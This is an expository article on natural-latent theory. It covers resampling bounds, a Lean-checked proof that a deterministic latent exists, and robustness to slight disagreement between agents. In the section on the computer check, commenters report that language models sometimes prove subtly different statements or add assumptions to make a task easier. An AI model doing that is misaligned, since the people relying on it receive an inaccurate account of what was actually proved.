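Q1 and Q2 each force the true distribution P to satisfy one redundancy condition, at a cost of r1 and r2. R comes from forcing one condition and then the other, first by making the latent depend on X2 alone and then by making the result depend on X1 alone. The theorem that Lorell posted, which holds in either order, limits the cost of doing both:

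D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q1) + D(P‖Q2) = r1 + r2

The proof, which came partly out of an exchange with a language model, uses the log-sum inequality. For non-negative numbers ai and bi, this states that

Σ ai log(ai/bi) ≥ (Σ ai) · log(Σ ai / Σ bi)

so adding terms together before comparing them can't increase a divergence. Hold X1 and Λ fixed, and for each value of X2 let a be P[X2|X1]·P[Λ|X1,X2] and b be P[X2|X1]·P[Λ|X2]. Summed over X2, the first gives P[Λ|X1] and the second gives R[Λ|X1]. The inequality therefore yields

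D(Q1‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q2)

The ratio of Q1 to R depends only on X1 and Λ, and P and Q1 agree about those two variables. The divergence from P to R therefore splits exactly:

D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q1) + D(Q1‖R)

Combining the two lines proves the theorem.

The alarm example doesn't contradict the saved theorem, which bounds R's error relative to the original distribution P. The resampled latent's error is D(Q2‖R), an average over the resampled distribution Q2. The combination that makes this error large, in which the first alarm is silent and the latent has the value "went off", never occurs under P, so it contributes nothing to D(P‖R). That divergence is about 1.7w bits, within the theorem's limit of 2w, however small w becomes. Under Q2 the same combination has probability w/2, and its logarithmic term makes the average disproportionately large compared with w. The theorem therefore shows that R remains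 a good approximation to P, but not that the resampled latent is itself a natural latent.

The bound also covers one redundancy condition followed by mediation. Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured this case and found no numerical violation. The case follows from the same proof if we exchange the roles of X1 and Λ, as in the August argument.

Lorell found numerically that the corresponding claim is false for arbitrary diagrams. Three copies of one fair coin toss, A, B and C, show why. The diagram with only an arrow from B to C makes A independent of the others and has an error of 1 bit. The diagram with arrows from A to B and from A to C holds exactly. If we impose the first diagram, B and C no longer depend on A. If we then impose the second on the result, B and C also become independent of each other, which leaves three independent tosses and an error of 2 bits. Each additional copy adds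 1 bit to the total.

The total error is still at most the second diagram's error plus k times the first's, where k is the number of variables. Imposing the second diagram uses conditional probabilities from the already factorized distribution, and each of the k conditionals can be wrong by at most the first diagram's error. The redundancy case has no factor of k because both factorizations keep P[X1,X2] unchanged, so only the latent's conditional can be wrong.

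### A resampling bound under Jensen–Shannon divergence

Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a resampling bound at the end of October by changing the error measure. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(P‖Q) = ½·D(P‖M) + ½·D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the information that one draw gives about which of the two distributions it came from, so it can't exceed 1 bit. Its square root is a metric, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The three-leg route therefore works without a Taylor expansion or a conversion at the end.

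Let a be the Jensen–Shannon error of the redundancy condition that resampling makes exact, b the error of the other redundancy condition, and m the mediation error. After resampling, the first error is zero, and the others satisfy

new redundancy error ≤ (2√a + √b)²
new mediation error ≤ (2√a + √m)²

The redundancy bound uses the same route as before. For mediation, the route goes from the resampled distribution to the original, then to the version of the original that factorizes through Λ, and then to the corresponding version of the resampled distribution. The last step is at most √a because processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. If all three original errors equal ε, both bounds are 9ε, the same constant as in August. A simpler form limits each new error to five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell tested the bounds on three binary variables,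 both at random and by using an optimiser to search for violations, and found none.

With the smoke alarms, the Jensen–Shannon redundancy error falls slightly on resampling, from about 0.62w to 0.56w bits, however small w is. Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, and a combination that is a trillion times more likely under one distribution than the other contributes at most its average probability under the two, in bits. KL divergence can multiply the combination's probability by the logarithm of that ratio.

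Lorell wasn't sure whether the theory should switch measures, and some commenters thought it shouldn't. One argued that anyone who wishes KL divergence were symmetric has probably picked the wrong tool, since it measures how much is lost by modelling a true distribution with a false one. Another defended it as the right measure for natural latents, because it measures how much worse a mind compresses and predicts when it uses a simplified model. Another obstacle is practical. A latent with small KL errors always has small Jensen–Shannon errors, so the new theorem applies to it, but the theorem's conclusion can't be turned back into a useful KL bound. The uniqueness bounds rely on the way KL errors split variable by variable into conditional informations and entropies, and Jensen–Shannon errors don't split this way.

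### The conjecture without the resampling step

None of the counterexamples refutes the original conjecture. In the building with two alarms, the first alarm's state is a deterministic natural latent even without resampling, with a largest error of 2w bits. Resampling fails as a way to construct a deterministic latent, but another method might still find one whenever a stochastic latent exists.

Gillen and Harwood looked for a direct counterexample by fixing the distribution of two binary observables and optimising the latent numerically, once for the stochastic errors and once for the deterministic ones. The largest ratio of deterministic to stochastic total error they found was about 1.82. It occurs for two fair coins that agree 89% of the time. The best deterministic total is 0.5 bits, achieved by a latent that copies one coin or is constant, while a noisy latent achieves about 0.275 bits.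 The noisy latent is more likely to take the coins' shared value when they agree, and is a fair toss when they disagree. A long search over observables with three values each found no larger credible ratio, with the highest near 1.79.

They took this as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, though with larger observables their optimiser could get stuck in many false optima. Numerical searches had also given a resampling factor of about 8 when the factor actually had no limit, so a search over small systems could not settle the conjecture. A proof by a different route settled it in August 2026.

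## The machine-checked bound for replacing a noisy latent by a deterministic one

The conjecture compares two totals. For any latent Λ, let S(Λ) be the sum of its three stochastic errors. For any function Γ of the observables, let T(Γ) be the sum of its three deterministic errors:

S(Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)
T(Γ) = I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2)

The conjecture is true if there is a constant C such that, for every pair of observables, the smallest T is at most C times the smallest S. On 11 August 2026, David Lorell announced a proof with C = 1771, written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Contributors have since reported values as low as 96. The smallest C that works is at least 1.948, according to another contributor, and Lorell expects it to be between about 2 and 5.

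### Copies and constants

Some deterministic latents are available for any distribution. One is a copy of X1. It mediates exactly and X1 determines it, so its only error is H(X1|X2). A copy of X2 likewise has a total error of H(X2|X1).

Another is a constant, whose only error is the mediation error, I(X1;X2). Hence for any distribution

smallest T ≤ min { I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) }

Copies work well when the observables nearly determine each other, and the constant works well when they are nearly independent, so the hard cases are the ones in between.

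Gillen and Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, use these latents to look for the worst ratio of T to S. They also limit the redundancy errors of every other function of the two observables. If Γ is such a function, then for someone who knows X1, the only uncertainty about Γ comes from X2:

H(Γ|X1) = H(X2|X1) − H(X2|X1,Γ) ≤ H(X2|X1)

The same holds with X1 and X2 exchanged.

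Gillen and Harwood's main test case is a pair of fair coins that disagree with probability q. A latent that copies either coin has a total error of h(q) bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. A constant latent has a total error of 1 − h(q) bits. When they optimised the deterministic latent numerically, its total error followed the smaller of these two values.

We can prove that no function of the coins does better. The four possible outcomes form a two-by-two grid, and joining each cell to its neighbours makes a square loop. A function that isn't constant must change value at least twice around the loop, since it has to return to its starting value. Each change separates two outcomes that share a value of one coin. When that coin shows that value, which happens half the time, someone who sees only that coin is missing h(q) bits about Γ. Each change therefore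 adds h(q)/2 bits of redundancy error, so a non-constant function has a total error of at least h(q).

### How much better a noisy latent can be

The noisy latent that Gillen and Harwood found, which tends to take the coins' shared value when they agree, beats both the copy and the constant. Its advantage is greatest when the coins disagree 11% of the time. At that rate, it takes the value of an agreeing pair with a probability of about 0.949, its mediation error is 0.072 bits, and each of its redundancy errors is 0.102 bits. The table gives the lowest total error for latents of this form at other rates of disagreement.

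| Coins disagree | Copy of one coin | Constant | Best noisy latent of this form | Smaller deterministic total divided by noisy total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.919 | 0.067 | 1.21 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 11% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 20% | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1.00 |

(Errors are in bits.)

The advantage disappears at 25% for a reason that is easier to see if we rewrite the stochastic total. With X for the pair of observables, the chain rule gives

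S(Λ) = I(X1;X2) + 3·I(Λ;X) − 2·I(Λ;X1) − 2·I(Λ;X2)

The first term is the cost of a constant, so the other three show whether adding information to the latent pays. Suppose Λ leans only very slightly towards the coins' shared value. Each coin alone then gives a share 1 − q of what both give about Λ, and the total becomes

S(Λ) ≈ I(X1;X2) + (4q − 1)·I(Λ;X)

Leaning lowers the total error only if q is less than one quarter. When q is above one quarter, a constant latent is a local minimum of the error, which Gillen and Harwood confirm by calculating the second derivatives.

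For fair coins, they nearly prove the conjecture. They express the best degree of leaning as a root of a degree-six polynomial, show that every small change to the resulting latent increases its total error, and find a peak ratio of 1.818. They believe no very different latent does better, but they have not proved it.

These ratios compare total errors, while the original bounty concerned the largest single error. The difference matters even for two coins. A reader of the bounty post proposed a case in which the coins disagree about 10% of the time and the latent is a hidden fair coin that each of them matches 90% of the time. All three errors of the hidden coin are about 0.09 bits. The largest error is 0.47 bits for a copy of either visible coin and 0.53 bits for a constant, both more than five times as large. The reader noted that some other deterministic latent might do better. A latent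 Γ that records only whether both coins show heads does better, with a mediation error of 0.007 bits and redundancy errors of 0.236 bits each. Its total error is slightly higher than the copy's, but its largest error is half as big, because copying puts the whole error on one condition.

By the argument about the loop, no other function of the two coins has a smaller largest error. The ratio of largest errors in this example is therefore 2.6, so the bounty's bound on the largest error cannot have a factor of two if the deterministic latent must be a function of the observables. The ratio of total errors might still be at most two.

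### Why copies and constants aren't enough

Gillen and Harwood hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that S(Λ) is always at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). A copy or a constant would then always be good enough. A commenter showed that this can't work, using an example in which each observable is a string of 2k random bits. The first k bits are the same in both strings and the rest are independent. All three quantities equal k, which can be arbitrarily large, but the shared k bits are an exact natural latent, with zero error.

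The field of tulips and sunflowers has the same structure, with the species as an exact natural latent. A general proof must therefore show that whenever a good noisy latent exists, the data contain something like the species or the shared half of the strings, even if the boundaries between the blocks are blurred.

Another of their attempts treated a noisy latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average of the errors of its parts. This gives an upper bound on the noisy latent's error, but the proof needs a lower bound. Some inequalities do limit the gap in the other direction, but the factor they produced could grow without limit. The method would also have left the mediation error to handle separately.

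In January 2026, Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two, and it was settled seven months later.

### What the theorem states

Lorell's theorem says that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of them such that

T(Γ) ≤ C · S(Λ) for every latent Λ

The constant is the same for all distributions, however many values the observables have. Unlike the failed 2025 proof, the theorem doesn't assume that every combination of values is possible. A single Γ satisfies the inequality for every Λ, because observables with finitely many values have only finitely many different functions, and we can choose the one with the smallest total.

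The latent can be continuous, like the bias of Carol's coin. The rewritten formula for S(Λ) depends only on the distributions over the observables that the latent's values imply, and on how often each distribution occurs. When the observables are finite, there is always a latent with finitely many values that gives the same total.

In the example of Carol's flips, the bias has a stochastic total of about 1.0 bit over her two batches. Rounding the share of heads in the first batch into ten bands gives a deterministic latent with a total of about 1.4 bits, so replacing the bias with a deterministic latent need only increase the total by a factor of about 1.4 at most. A bound with a factor of 1771, or even 96, would be uninformative here, because a constant latent has a total of only 3.88 bits.

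In the bounty's version of the problem, each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε. Their total is at most 3ε, so T(Γ), and therefore each deterministic error, is at most 3Cε. The factor 3C is 5,313 when C = 1771 and 288 when C = 96. The theorem therefore proves the conjecture in principle, but not with the small multiple of ε that Wentworth and Lorell wanted.

### What the computer check covers

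Lorell spent about a month developing the proof with large language models. He thought a prose version would be unreadable, so he published the proof only in Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and a few standard axioms. The kernel would reject a step like the faulty Taylor expansion of 2025, which looked reasonable to its authors and to most readers.

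A sceptical reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the definitions and the final statement. Those still need careful reading, because the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. One commenter warned that a language model can easily prove something subtly different from what its user asked for, and another had seen models add assumptions to make the task easier.

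There is independent evidence that the statement is right. Before Lorell's announcement, another person had written a formal version of the conjecture without AI. A short piece of connecting code was later enough to derive that version from Lorell's theorem. The same person also ran the solution through a checker designed to resist deliberate tricks, which ordinary Lean checking may miss. A third reader examined Lorell's definitions and final statement and found them correct.

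The formal check also affected what people were willing to believe. One reader had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's model Claude Fable to prove the conjecture, and the model had produced a claimed proof of a similar result with a large constant. The reader then asked for a Lean version. Over another week the model found and repaired dozens of flaws, and the reader gave up without knowing how much of the argument was sound.

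However, the proof offers little understanding. When a commenter asked why such a simple statement seemed to have no simple proof, Lorell said he had no idea. He had not studied the proof's internals closely, which he considered both a drawback and a selling point of working in Lean.

The theorem also gives no practical way to find Γ, only a proof that one exists with an error within the bound. In principle, a computer could try every function, but two observables with ten values each have 100 combinations, and there are about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways to group them. This is an obstacle to the dataset search proposed in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, whose last step was to compute the deterministic variable behind each stochastic latent. Lorell lists a constructive proof among the things he would most like to have.

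### How large the constant is

Other people began to lower the constant soon after the announcement, through pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and comments under Lorell's post. Not all of these improvements have the same standing as the theorem he announced.

| Value | Where it appears | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1771 | Lorell's announced theorem | Lean proof, connected to an independently written statement |
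| C = 698 | A pull request | Lean proof, which a reviewer's AI model rebuilt from a clean copy |
| C = 96 | A later pull request, announced in a comment | Lean proof reported by its contributor |
| C about 1.838 | Lorell's announcement | Numerical experiments, with no proof |
| C at least 1.948 | A comment linking to separate code | Lower bound reported by its contributor |

The figure of 698 came from work with Claude Fable. A commenter then had Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, check the pull request. It reported that the whole proof compiled with no missing steps and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. But it also found that 698 applied to an internal result, while the theorems that other users would normally import still used 1771.

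One of the main tools behind the bound of 698, described in the same check, is maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. If it is below one half, no small change to a constant latent lowers the total error, whatever the observables are, but if it is above one half, some small change does. For two fair coins that disagree with probability q, the maximal correlation is 1 − 2q, which equals one half at the 25% threshold.

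To see why, consider a latent that depends only slightly on the observables, through a zero-mean function f of the pair. The information that X1 gives about the latent, as a share of what the pair gives, is the share of f's variance that X1 predicts. The shares for X1 and X2 can add up to at most 1 plus the maximal correlation. By the formula for S(Λ), such a latent has a lower S(Λ) than a constant one only if the shares add up to more than 3/2, which requires a maximal correlation above 1/2. This argument covers only latents near a constant, so it doesn't prove the theorem, but it shows why correlation between functions of the observables matters.

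The best evidence for a lower bound on the constant was at first a numerical ratio of about 1.82 for two coins. Lorell's experiments repeatedly gave about 1.838, which he took to be roughly the true constant. A commenter doubted this and soon reported a lower bound of 1.948. This is higher than anything Gillen and Harwood's searches had found, so their failure to find a worse case was weaker evidence than it seemed.

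If both the pull request for 96 and the lower bound are correct, the true constant is between 1.948 and 96. Lorell wants to close this gap mainly because he expects a nearly exact bound to come with a more informative proof. If the true value is 2, a proof that gives a constant of 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true. The contributor who reached a double-digit constant thought a single-digit one was not far off.

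### Why the mediation error can't be held fixed

The theorem limits only a sum, so Γ might have a much larger error than Λ on one condition and a smaller error on another. One contributor wanted a cleaner result, in which Γ mediates at least as well as Λ and Γ's redundancy error is at most a constant times Λ's. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which another commenter posted.

Take the two fair coins again, disagreeing with probability q. Let the latent reveal X1 with probability t, using an independent random choice, and otherwise be blank. Its errors are

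I(X1;X2|Λ) = (1 − t)·(1 − h(q))
I(Λ;X1|X2) = t·h(q)
I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0

We now want a function Γ whose mediation error is no larger than the noisy latent's. A constant has a mediation error of 1 − h(q), which is slightly too large for any t above zero. By the argument about the loop, every other function has a total redundancy error of at least h(q), and a copy of one coin achieves exactly that. The best permitted function therefore has 1/t times the redundancy error of the noisy latent, and t can be arbitrarily small.

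For example, suppose the coins disagree 11% of the time and the latent reveals X1 once in 100 draws. The latent has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A constant exceeds the mediation target by only 0.005 bits, but any excess rules it out, and the alternative has a redundancy error of 0.5 bits.

The failure depends on requiring Γ to mediate at least as well as the original latent. If we allow Γ an extra 0.05 bits of mediation error, a constant qualifies whenever t is at most 10%, and the ratio in this example can't exceed 10. If we allow Γ twice the latent's mediation error, a constant qualifies up to t = 50%, and the ratio can't exceed 2. The contributor accepted that the strict version is false and began looking at a weaker one.

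The example also shows why adding the errors is reasonable. The noisy latent switches at random between a copy and a constant, and each of its errors is the average of theirs, weighted by how often it uses each. Its total is therefore a weighted average of their totals, so the better of the two does at least as well. The same holds for any latent that switches at random between deterministic ones, provided its value shows which one is in use. A noisy latent can beat every deterministic latent on the total only if its value doesn't always show this, as with the one that leans towards the coins' shared value.

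A natural next version of the theorem would give mediation a different weight from redundancy. For a weight w, the deterministic total would be

w·I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2)

with the same weight on the mediation error of Λ. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1. It implies a bound for every other weight too, but with a constant of C·w if w is above 1 and C/w if w is below 1. With ten times as much weight on mediation, for instance, 96 becomes 960. Whether a single constant works for all weights is an open question, and the counterexample above doesn't rule it out.

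### More than two observables

Another contributor, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, has published Lean proofs of a similar bound for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The original proof covered all-but-one redundancy, although the contributor had meant to prove the bound for any-one redundancy. The updated code covers both conditions and every one in between, such as recovering the latent after losing any two or three observables.

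These proofs are in a separate collection of code, and the contributor has checked that the definitions and statements are the intended ones. The extension was not certain in advance, because the methods behind the bound of 698 are specific to two observables.

For some latents, grouping the observables avoids a constant that depends on their number. Grouping never raises the mediation error, so Lorell's theorem gives a useful bound for two groups with its original C, as long as each group is about as informative about the latent as all the observables together. Either group then nearly determines the resulting function Γ, which may be enough for a quantity like the temperature of a gas, which can be estimated from either half of the container.

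### One variable that every agent's latent determines

Combining Lorell's theorem with the uniqueness theorem gives a guarantee for noisy latents that neither gives alone. Let Γ be the function with the smallest total error. Γ depends only on the joint distribution of the observables, so everyone who agrees on that distribution can in principle compute the same Γ without knowing anyone else's latent. If two functions tie for the smallest total error, people also need to agree on a rule for choosing between them.

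Suppose Bob has a latent Λ with a stochastic total of S. Bob's latent is the mediator and Γ is the redundant variable, so the theorem of Wentworth and Lorell, with each error counted once, gives

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2)

The first term on the right is at most S. The other two are part of T(Γ), so together they are at most C·S. Therefore

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ (C + 1)·S

The same holds for Alice's latent, or anyone else's, with that person's total in place of S. The agents' latents don't have to be independent given the observables. If Bob's three errors add up to 0.001 bits, his latent leaves at most 0.097 bits of Γ unknown with C = 96, and at most 1.77 bits with C = 1771.

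We can also limit what Γ leaves out. In the uniqueness theorem for noisy latents, let Γ be the mediator and Λ the redundant latent. Since Γ is a function of the observables, the independence condition holds automatically, and

I(Λ;X|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Γ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)

The left side is the information about the observables that Bob's latent has and Γ lacks. When we add this inequality to the one for H(Γ|Λ), every error of Λ and every error of Γ appears exactly once on the right:

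H(Γ|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Γ) ≤ S(Λ) + T(Γ) ≤ (C + 1)·S(Λ)

The bound of (C + 1)·S therefore covers both directions together. Bob's latent nearly determines Γ, and Γ contains nearly all the information in Bob's latent about the observables. The rest of his latent is noise, such as the roll of a die in another room, which no bound on S can limit.

Two agents who only want to know how much information about the observables their latents share can do better without Γ. The uniqueness theorem for noisy latents compares the two latents directly, with no factor of C, provided they are independent given the observables. But that theorem does not show whether there is a definite variable that both latents nearly determine. Γ is such a variable, and its errors limit how well it can stand in for both. If Γ is constant, both latents determine it trivially, but Γ can be constant only if every agent's total is at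 least I(X1;X2)/C.

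## When two agents disagree slightly about the observables

Every bound so far assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call Agreement on Observables. Alice and Bob may disagree about anything else. The theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but not in this condition, and two people who have learned from different experience will rarely meet it exactly.

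The proof needs the condition because it puts both latents into one joint distribution. Alice's redundancy errors are averages over her distribution, P, and Bob's mediation error is an average over his, Q. If P and Q differ, ε_med + 2ε_red adds errors from different distributions, and the theorem no longer applies to the sum.

A small KL divergence between P and Q does not guarantee that the bound grows by only a similarly small amount. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, June 2024) gives a counterexample.

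### A million-bit channel

A channel takes in a string of a million random bits, X1, and outputs a string of a million bits, X2. Either it works and X2 = X1, or it is broken and X2 is random and unrelated to X1. Alice gives the broken case a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, while Bob gives the working case that same probability.

The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, and evidence of that size is easy to get. If Bob saw the first 50 bits arrive unchanged, he would give the channel about even odds of working, and after 60 bits he would be nearly sure that it works.

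Alice's latent is X1. It mediates exactly, and the only uncertainty about it given X2 comes from the broken case, which adds about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or less than a billionth of a bit. Bob's latent is empty. Anyone can recover an empty latent, and the only dependence it leaves unexplained is what Bob expects from the working case, again less than a billionth of a bit. Each latent is therefore almost perfectly natural for the agent who uses it, but Alice's contains a million bits about the observables and Bob's contains none.

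Suppose the strings have N bits and the unlikely case has probability 2^−M. Then the errors are about N/2^M, the divergence is about M, and the latents differ by N bits. If N is large but much smaller than 2^M, the errors are tiny and the difference between the latents can be exponentially larger than the divergence.

### A string that is copied one time in a hundred

A smaller example shows which part of the theorem fails. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 1,000 bits. Bob thinks they are independent and uniform. Alice agrees, except that she assigns 1% probability to X2 being a copy of X1.

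If Bob is right, Alice's predictions cost her very little:

D(Q‖P) ≈ log2(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits

Bob would need about 70 pairs of strings, on average, to gather one bit of evidence against Alice's distribution. Under his own distribution, the empty latent is exactly natural. Alice's latent records whether X2 was copied and, if so, the string, and it mediates exactly. Someone who sees only one of the strings can't tell whether copying occurred, which has a 1% probability under Alice's distribution, so each redundancy error is the entropy of that event, 0.081 bits. The latent's own entropy is those 0.081 bits plus 1% of the string's 1,000 bits, or 10.08 bits.

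Bob's latent leaves all 10.08 bits of Alice's unknown, although the uniqueness theorem appears to guarantee at most 0.16 bits if we ignore the disagreement and add up the errors. With strings of a million bits, it would leave about 10,000 bits unknown, but the redundancy errors and D(Q‖P) would stay the same, so we can't fix the bound by multiplying them by any constant.

### The missing error term

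The theorem applies only when we measure every error under the same distribution. Under Alice's distribution, Bob's empty latent is a poor mediator because it leaves all 9.92 bits of the dependence she expects between the strings. Adding her two redundancy errors gives 10.08 bits, exactly the amount left unknown, so the bound is tight here. The naive calculation leaves out the increase in Bob's mediation error when we move from his distribution to hers.

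If Bob's latent mediates exactly under Q, we can limit that rise. Suppose we draw the observables from P and then draw Λ from Bob's conditional distribution, Q[Λ|X]. The result differs from Bob's joint distribution only in how it treats X, so the divergence between the two is D(P‖Q). Bob's joint distribution factorizes exactly as the mediation diagram requires. By factorization transfer, the mediation error under P is therefore at most D(P‖Q), and

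H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ D(P‖Q) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2)

with all the entropies taken under P. The divergence that matters is the one from Alice's distribution to Bob's. For the copied string this is 9.92 bits, not 0.0145, because a single copied pair would come as an enormous surprise to Bob.

The same inequality covers a milder kind of disagreement. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026) gives an example in which two observers see the same fair bit, but with probability 1% a fresh random bit replaces the second observer's copy. The information that both can extract with certainty drops from 1 bit to zero, while their mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits. This is essentially the tiny-mixtures problem, according to the post, but it is much less serious for two agents. If Alice expects perfect copies and Bob expects the 1% noise, D(P‖Q) is 0.007 bits, so any exact mediator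 under Bob's model leaves at most 0.007 bits of uncertainty about the shared bit.

For the million-bit channel, the inequality would allow a gap of only about 50 bits, yet the actual gap is a million bits. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because Bob's empty latent mediates only approximately. It fails to mediate when the strings match. Bob assigns that event a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ and Alice assigns it nearly 1, so the failure adds little to his average error but accounts for most of hers.

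Bob could have chosen an exact mediator, such as a record of whether the channel works and, if so, the string. Under his distribution this record has less than a billionth of a bit of entropy, so for him it hardly differs from the empty latent. But if we apply the record to the strings Alice expects, it nearly always contains the string.

### Is 50 bits a small disagreement?

In several replies, commenters questioned whether the result is a defect. One imagined a short neuroscience paper that decides between two theories of the brain. Reading it would give researchers few bits of information, but ought to change how they divide the brain into parts. The commenter also saw no fixed relation between the size of a system and the number of bits needed to overturn a model of it, since researchers could learn the same result from raw data, the full paper or its abstract. Another commenter expected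 such jumps near phase changes, but hoped they would be rare.

A third commenter was more worried. Natural latents were partly meant to let people specify a concept by pointing to shared observables, and the example shows that the observables aren't enough even when two models are close in KL divergence. The first commenter answered that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, and that two realistic sets of training data needn't differ in the way P and Q do.

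*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* concedes that the two distributions look very different and that another measure of closeness might be better. Wentworth is reluctant to give up KL divergence because he wants to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which requires information-theoretic bounds that hold globally.

The counterexample also works when the divergence is much smaller than 50 bits. Suppose the channel is used on only one occasion in 10,000, and both agents can see when it is idle. Bob's latent now records only whether the channel is in use. Every divergence and error shrinks by a factor of 10,000. The average gap between the latents shrinks by the same factor, but the gap is still 100 bits when the channel is in use.

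| | Million-bit channel | Same channel, mostly idle | Copied string |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(P‖Q), from Alice's distribution to Bob's | 50 | 0.005 | 9.92 |
| D(Q‖P), from Bob's distribution to Alice's | 50 | 0.005 | 0.0145 |
| Bound if we ignore the disagreement | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.16 |
| Bob's mediation error under Alice's distribution | 1,000,000 | 100 | 9.92 |
| Alice's latent left unknown by Bob's | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10.08 |

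(All values are in bits.)

So even a tiny KL divergence in both directions doesn't limit the gap in bits, though it does limit how often Bob's best guess of Alice's latent is wrong. Let t be the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities the two agents give to the same event. t is small whenever either KL divergence is small.

Suppose Bob's latent mediates exactly under Q, and take the best guess of Alice's latent from X1 alone and the best guess from X2 alone. Under P, each is wrong with probability at most ε_red/2, so they differ with probability at most ε_red. Under Q, they differ with probability at most ε_red + t. Given Bob's latent, the two guesses are independent under Q, and independent variables can't match more often than the likeliest value of either one occurs. Bob can therefore predict the first guess with an error rate of at most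 ε_red + t. Returning to P adds another t, and going from the first guess to Alice's latent adds ε_red/2:

probability of a wrong guess ≤ 1.5ε_red + 2t

If Bob's latent mediates only approximately, the bound also includes a term proportional to √ε_med. For the copied string, t is 0.01 and the limit is 14%, while the true error rate is 1%. For the mostly idle channel, the limit is about 2 in 10,000. For the original channel, t is almost 1 and the inequality gives no useful limit, which is consistent with how far apart those two distributions seem.

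Agents who nearly agree in this sense can almost always translate between their latents, but when they can't, one latent may contain any number of bits that the other lacks.

### Latents that survive a change of distribution

Another option is to keep KL divergence and restrict the choice of latent. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests using the redrawn set, the latent obtained by resampling all the observables at once. For Alice, the redrawn strings are almost always copies of the originals, while for Bob they are almost always noise. The amount of information the latent carries about X still differs between the agents by about a million bits, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about X.

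An addendum of 9 July 2024 generalises this agreement, though it compares the two agents' distributions of the redrawn set given X. The redraws are independent given X, so the divergence between those distributions is a sum with one term for each observable. By the chain rule, no term exceeds D(P‖Q), and so with n observables

E[D(P[Λ|X] ‖ Q[Λ|X])] ≤ n · D(P‖Q)

The bound is essentially exact for both the channel (100 bits) and the copied string (19.8 bits). The terms that the proof adds measure disagreement about one string on its own, and they are zero here because each string is uniform under both distributions. Wentworth expects the proof to be wasteful in typical cases, and calls the bound mediocre because of the factor of n.

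A commenter doubted that realistic agents would look for one latent over the whole mixture. Someone with two incompatible hypotheses usually keeps separate concepts for each and tries to find out which hypothesis is true. In these examples, the corresponding latent records whether the string was copied and, if so, what it was. Whatever probability w an agent gives to copying, this latent mediates exactly, and each redundancy error is the entropy of an event with probability w, which is at most 1 bit. Alice and Bob could therefore both use it for strings of any length, even if they disagreed strongly about w.

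*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (August 2024) proves a theorem that uses the same kind of stability. Its example is a weighted average of several models of share prices. If a latent such as "market conditions" is approximately natural over the average, and stays so when the weights change, then it is approximately natural over each model separately. If one of the models returned random prices, shifting weight onto it would reveal that the latent is not approximately natural over that model. Bob's empty latent fails the same test because it stops mediating once the working channel gets appreciable weight.

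The June post's third suggestion is that both agents look for latents over the environment's true distribution instead of their own distributions. Neither agent can observe the true distribution directly, so each would still have to rely on an estimate.

### Shared data in place of shared probabilities

In a comment on the forum version of the September 2025 paper, one reader pointed out why a theorem that tolerated slight disagreement about the observables would be valuable. If such a theorem held, a superintelligence that predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do would need to have concepts there that map approximately onto human ones. Wentworth replied that the theorems aren't always robust to approximate agreement on the observables. He suggested a partial workaround using a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers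 every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* sets out this version. It replaces random variables with particular strings of data, x1 to xn, and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string. A latent is now part of a compressed description:

- Λ mediates if Λ, together with one extra string for each data point, is nearly the shortest description of the whole dataset in which Λ and the i-th extra string are enough to produce xi.
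- Λ' is redundant if, for every data point separately, Λ' and some extra string together are nearly the shortest description of that data point.

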